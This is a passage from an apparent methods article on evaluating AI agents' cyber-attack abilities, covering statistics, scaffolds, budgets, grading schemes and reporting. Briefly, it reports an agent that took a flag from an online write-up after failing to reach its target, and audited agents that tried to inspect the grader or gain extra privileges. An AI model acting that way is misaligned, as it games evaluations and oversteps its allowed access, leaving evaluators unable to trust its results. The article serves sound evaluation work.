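| Never published | 70% | 55% | 15 points |

Closing the main route causes a 15-point drop even when the agent has no write-up to remember. The drop on published targets is 30 points, so reliance on published material accounts for the other 15. The published targets were easier to begin with, but that difference cancels out because the comparison uses only the drops.

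This assumes that, if neither set had been published, closing the main route would have lowered both success rates by the same number of points. It is just as reasonable to assume that both rates would have fallen by the same proportion. The rate for the unpublished targets fell to 79% of its original value (55 / 70), and 79% of 80% is about 63%. On that assumption, reliance on published material explains 13 points instead of 15.

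An unpublished target can still be vulnerable to familiar techniques. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) tested attacks on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and saw agents use general techniques from their training rather than copy known attacks word for word. The 15 points therefore measure reliance on write-ups of these particular targets. An agent could misapply a standard technique equally often in both sets.

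The assessor can avoid comparing two sets of targets by writing a solution to an unpublished target and adding it to the agent's library in a random half of the runs. The target is then the same with and without the solution. However, this shows how the agent uses something it has just read, and a model may treat what it learned in training differently.

### How many runs are enough?

A standard error is the typical size of the error that chance produces in an estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for a success rate *p* over *n* independent runs, which is √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*). The 15-point result combines four success rates, so its standard error is:

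√[(0.80 × 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.55 × 0.45) / *n*]

With 50 runs in each of the four cells, the standard error is about 13 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −11 to 41 points, so the result is compatible with no reliance on write-ups. With 200 runs per cell, the standard error is about 7 points and the interval runs from 2 to 28 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 15 points, an assessor needs about 300 runs per cell, or 1,200 in total.

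These numbers assume that every run uses a different target. Runs on the same target aren't independent, because they share whatever makes it easy or hard. If an agent has no knowledge of the service on one machine, ten failures there provide little more information than one. Miller warns against pooling such runs as if they were independent.

*GYROval* (2026), which evaluates cultural values in language models, gives a standard correction called the design effect:

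Design effect = 1 + ρ(*m* − 1)

Here *m* is the number of runs per target, and ρ is the correlation between runs on the same target. The assessor multiplies the standard error by the square root of the design effect. In one of Miller's examples, the probability of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across targets, which makes ρ one third. The precision of 200 runs per cell then depends heavily on how the assessor divides them among targets.

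| Targets per cell | Runs per target | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 6.6 points |
| 100 | 2 | 7.6 points |
| 40 | 5 | 10.1 points |
| 20 | 10 | 13.2 points |

Ten runs on each of 20 targets give an estimate no more precise than single runs on 50 targets. With 20 targets per cell, the standard error would not fall below 12 points, however many runs were added. This is a serious problem for security tests, which often use fewer than 20 targets because each takes so much work to build.

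Pairing recovers some of the precision. Each target appears in both a published and an altered version, so the assessor can calculate the drop for each target and see how much the drops vary. If scores on the two versions have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error with 200 targets and one run each falls from 6.6 to about 5.5 points.

*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, handles repeated runs by resampling whole groups instead of individual runs. Here, each target would be a group. But standard methods understate the uncertainty when there are few groups. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50, and reports that with 11 to 20 groups, a test designed to have a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 8 to 12%.

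### What else could explain the result?

In one run that Milner and colleagues examined, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach its target, so it found the organisers' write-up online and took the flag from it. The agent changed its plan after an obstacle, but that change is no evidence of how it would attack the target. The simplest remedy is to block internet access and give every run the same offline documentation.

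An agent has to fail on an altered target before it can succeed, so a budget that suits the published version may be too small. Nearly all the failures in Honarvar and colleagues' experiment came from running out of tokens. An assessor should allow enough for the slower route and report success at several points along the way.

The unit of the budget also matters. Lee and Brumley limit each run to 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking and one tool call. They argue that a cost limit penalises models with expensive providers, and a time limit penalises slow ones. Under another benchmark's two-hour limit, some models got about eight times as many turns as others. Turns aren't perfectly equal either, since an agent may write one script that does the work of twenty calls.

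**Scaffold quality.** A scaffold can affect persistence without changing the final score, as Bouchari and colleagues found with their planner. Lee and Brumley tested models with and without coaching messages during the run. With coaching, GPT-5.5 reached the middle level of their scale on 22 flaws instead of 13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8. Gemini's failures to connect to its provider also roughly tripled with coaching.

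One coaching message was used to prompt a model that had stopped early to continue. On an unsolvable control, that message would push an agent to abandon its correct conclusion that the task can't be solved. The assessor should leave the message out and test at least two scaffolds.

An agent that recognises a test may assume that a solution exists and persist longer than it would elsewhere. It is unclear how often this happens in cyber tests. An audit of 615 *ExploitBench* runs produced 19 serious warnings about agents trying to inspect the grading system or gain extra privileges. But the agents had to call the grader to check their work, so they already knew about it, and the warnings are not evidence that they would behave differently on a real target.

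The assessor can test whether the agent assumes every challenge is solvable by telling it, in a random half of the runs, that the target may be secure. If the agent correctly stops much more often in those runs, it was probably relying on that assumption. None of the instructions should promise a solution, and a realistic objective, such as a particular customer record, hints at a solvable challenge less than a flag does.

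### Grading by level or by checkpoint

*ExploitBench* and DeepRed, the benchmark that Al-Kaswan and colleagues built, both give credit for partial progress. They treat a change of route very differently.

*ExploitBench* covers 41 known flaws and divides an attack into 16 abilities at five levels, from reaching the flawed code to running code of the attacker's choice. A program tests whether the agent's submission demonstrates each ability. It changes the test values between rounds, so a value copied from a write-up fails. The agent can take any route and isn't penalized for changing its plan.

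This grading shows how far an agent got, but not what it did after it got stuck. Suppose two agents reach the middle level at turn 40 and get no further. They get the same score even if one tries the same idea for 260 turns and the other tries ten ideas. The benchmark records when an agent first reaches each level, so an assessor can at least find long stretches without a new level and read those parts of the transcript.

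Lee and Brumley report that agents stalled with widely varying amounts of budget left, and conclude that reasoning limited them more than the number of turns. In some cases the agents may have quit early, since GPT-5.5 reached the middle level on nine more flaws when coached. But coaching didn't get the model past that level, so their conclusion looks stronger for the hardest steps.

They also use the best of three runs as their headline result. That score helps estimate what an attacker could achieve with several tries, but it can hide a failure to adapt. If success on every target fell from 80% to 50% per run, the best-of-three score would fall only from 99% to 88%. An assessment of plan revision should also report the average over all runs.

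DeepRed takes its checkpoints from public write-ups, and each of its challenges has a single solution path. The checkpoints can show that an agent found a password but never used it, which the levels in *ExploitBench* might miss. But on an altered target, the same checkpoints would penalise plan revision, because an agent that reached the records by the alternative route would skip most of the published steps. It could score lower than an agent that stopped halfway along the published route.

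Al-Kaswan and colleagues recommend a separate list of checkpoints for each path when a challenge has several. With separate lists, a program could often detect when an agent switched paths, and a judge would only need to review the unclear cases. DeepRed's regular prompts to reflect also make it easier to tell when an agent changed its hypothesis. But the prompts may cause the change, so some runs should omit them.

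A practical assessment would combine deterministic checks for results that every route must produce, such as access to the records machine, with separate checkpoints for the steps along each route.

### What a report should disclose

A reader who has to make a deployment decision needs enough detail to judge whether the result applies to the system in question. At a minimum, a report should disclose:

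- the exact model, scaffold, instructions, tools, library and internet access
- the budget, and success rates at several points within it
- which targets had public write-ups, and whether these appeared before the model's training cutoff
- how each alteration closed the published route, and how the assessor checked the controls
- the number of targets and runs, every run excluded and why, and standard errors calculated across targets
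- how each successful run got its result, and how well judges agreed with people
- false claims, wrong stops and actions out of scope
- which defences were present, since an undefended range says little about an attack that somebody is trying to stop

Scoring models on how they got their results can change their ranking. When Milner and colleagues counted only flags backed by an attack, every model's score fell by 17 to 23%, and the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.60 with the old one.

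Anyone deciding whether to release a model should look mainly at its success on altered targets, measured with the best available scaffold and a generous budget. The drop in success between original and altered targets doesn't measure danger. An agent that falls from 90% to 60% relies more on familiar routes than one that falls from 20% to 18%, but it is far more likely to break into an altered target. A company that wants to use an agent for its own penetration tests also needs to know how often the agent falsely reports success, gives up on a vulnerable system or attacks something outside the agreed scope.

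Publishing the full set of targets would let others check the results, but it would also turn the set into training material. The assessor can instead publish the design and the scores, and give an independent reviewer private access to the targets and transcripts.
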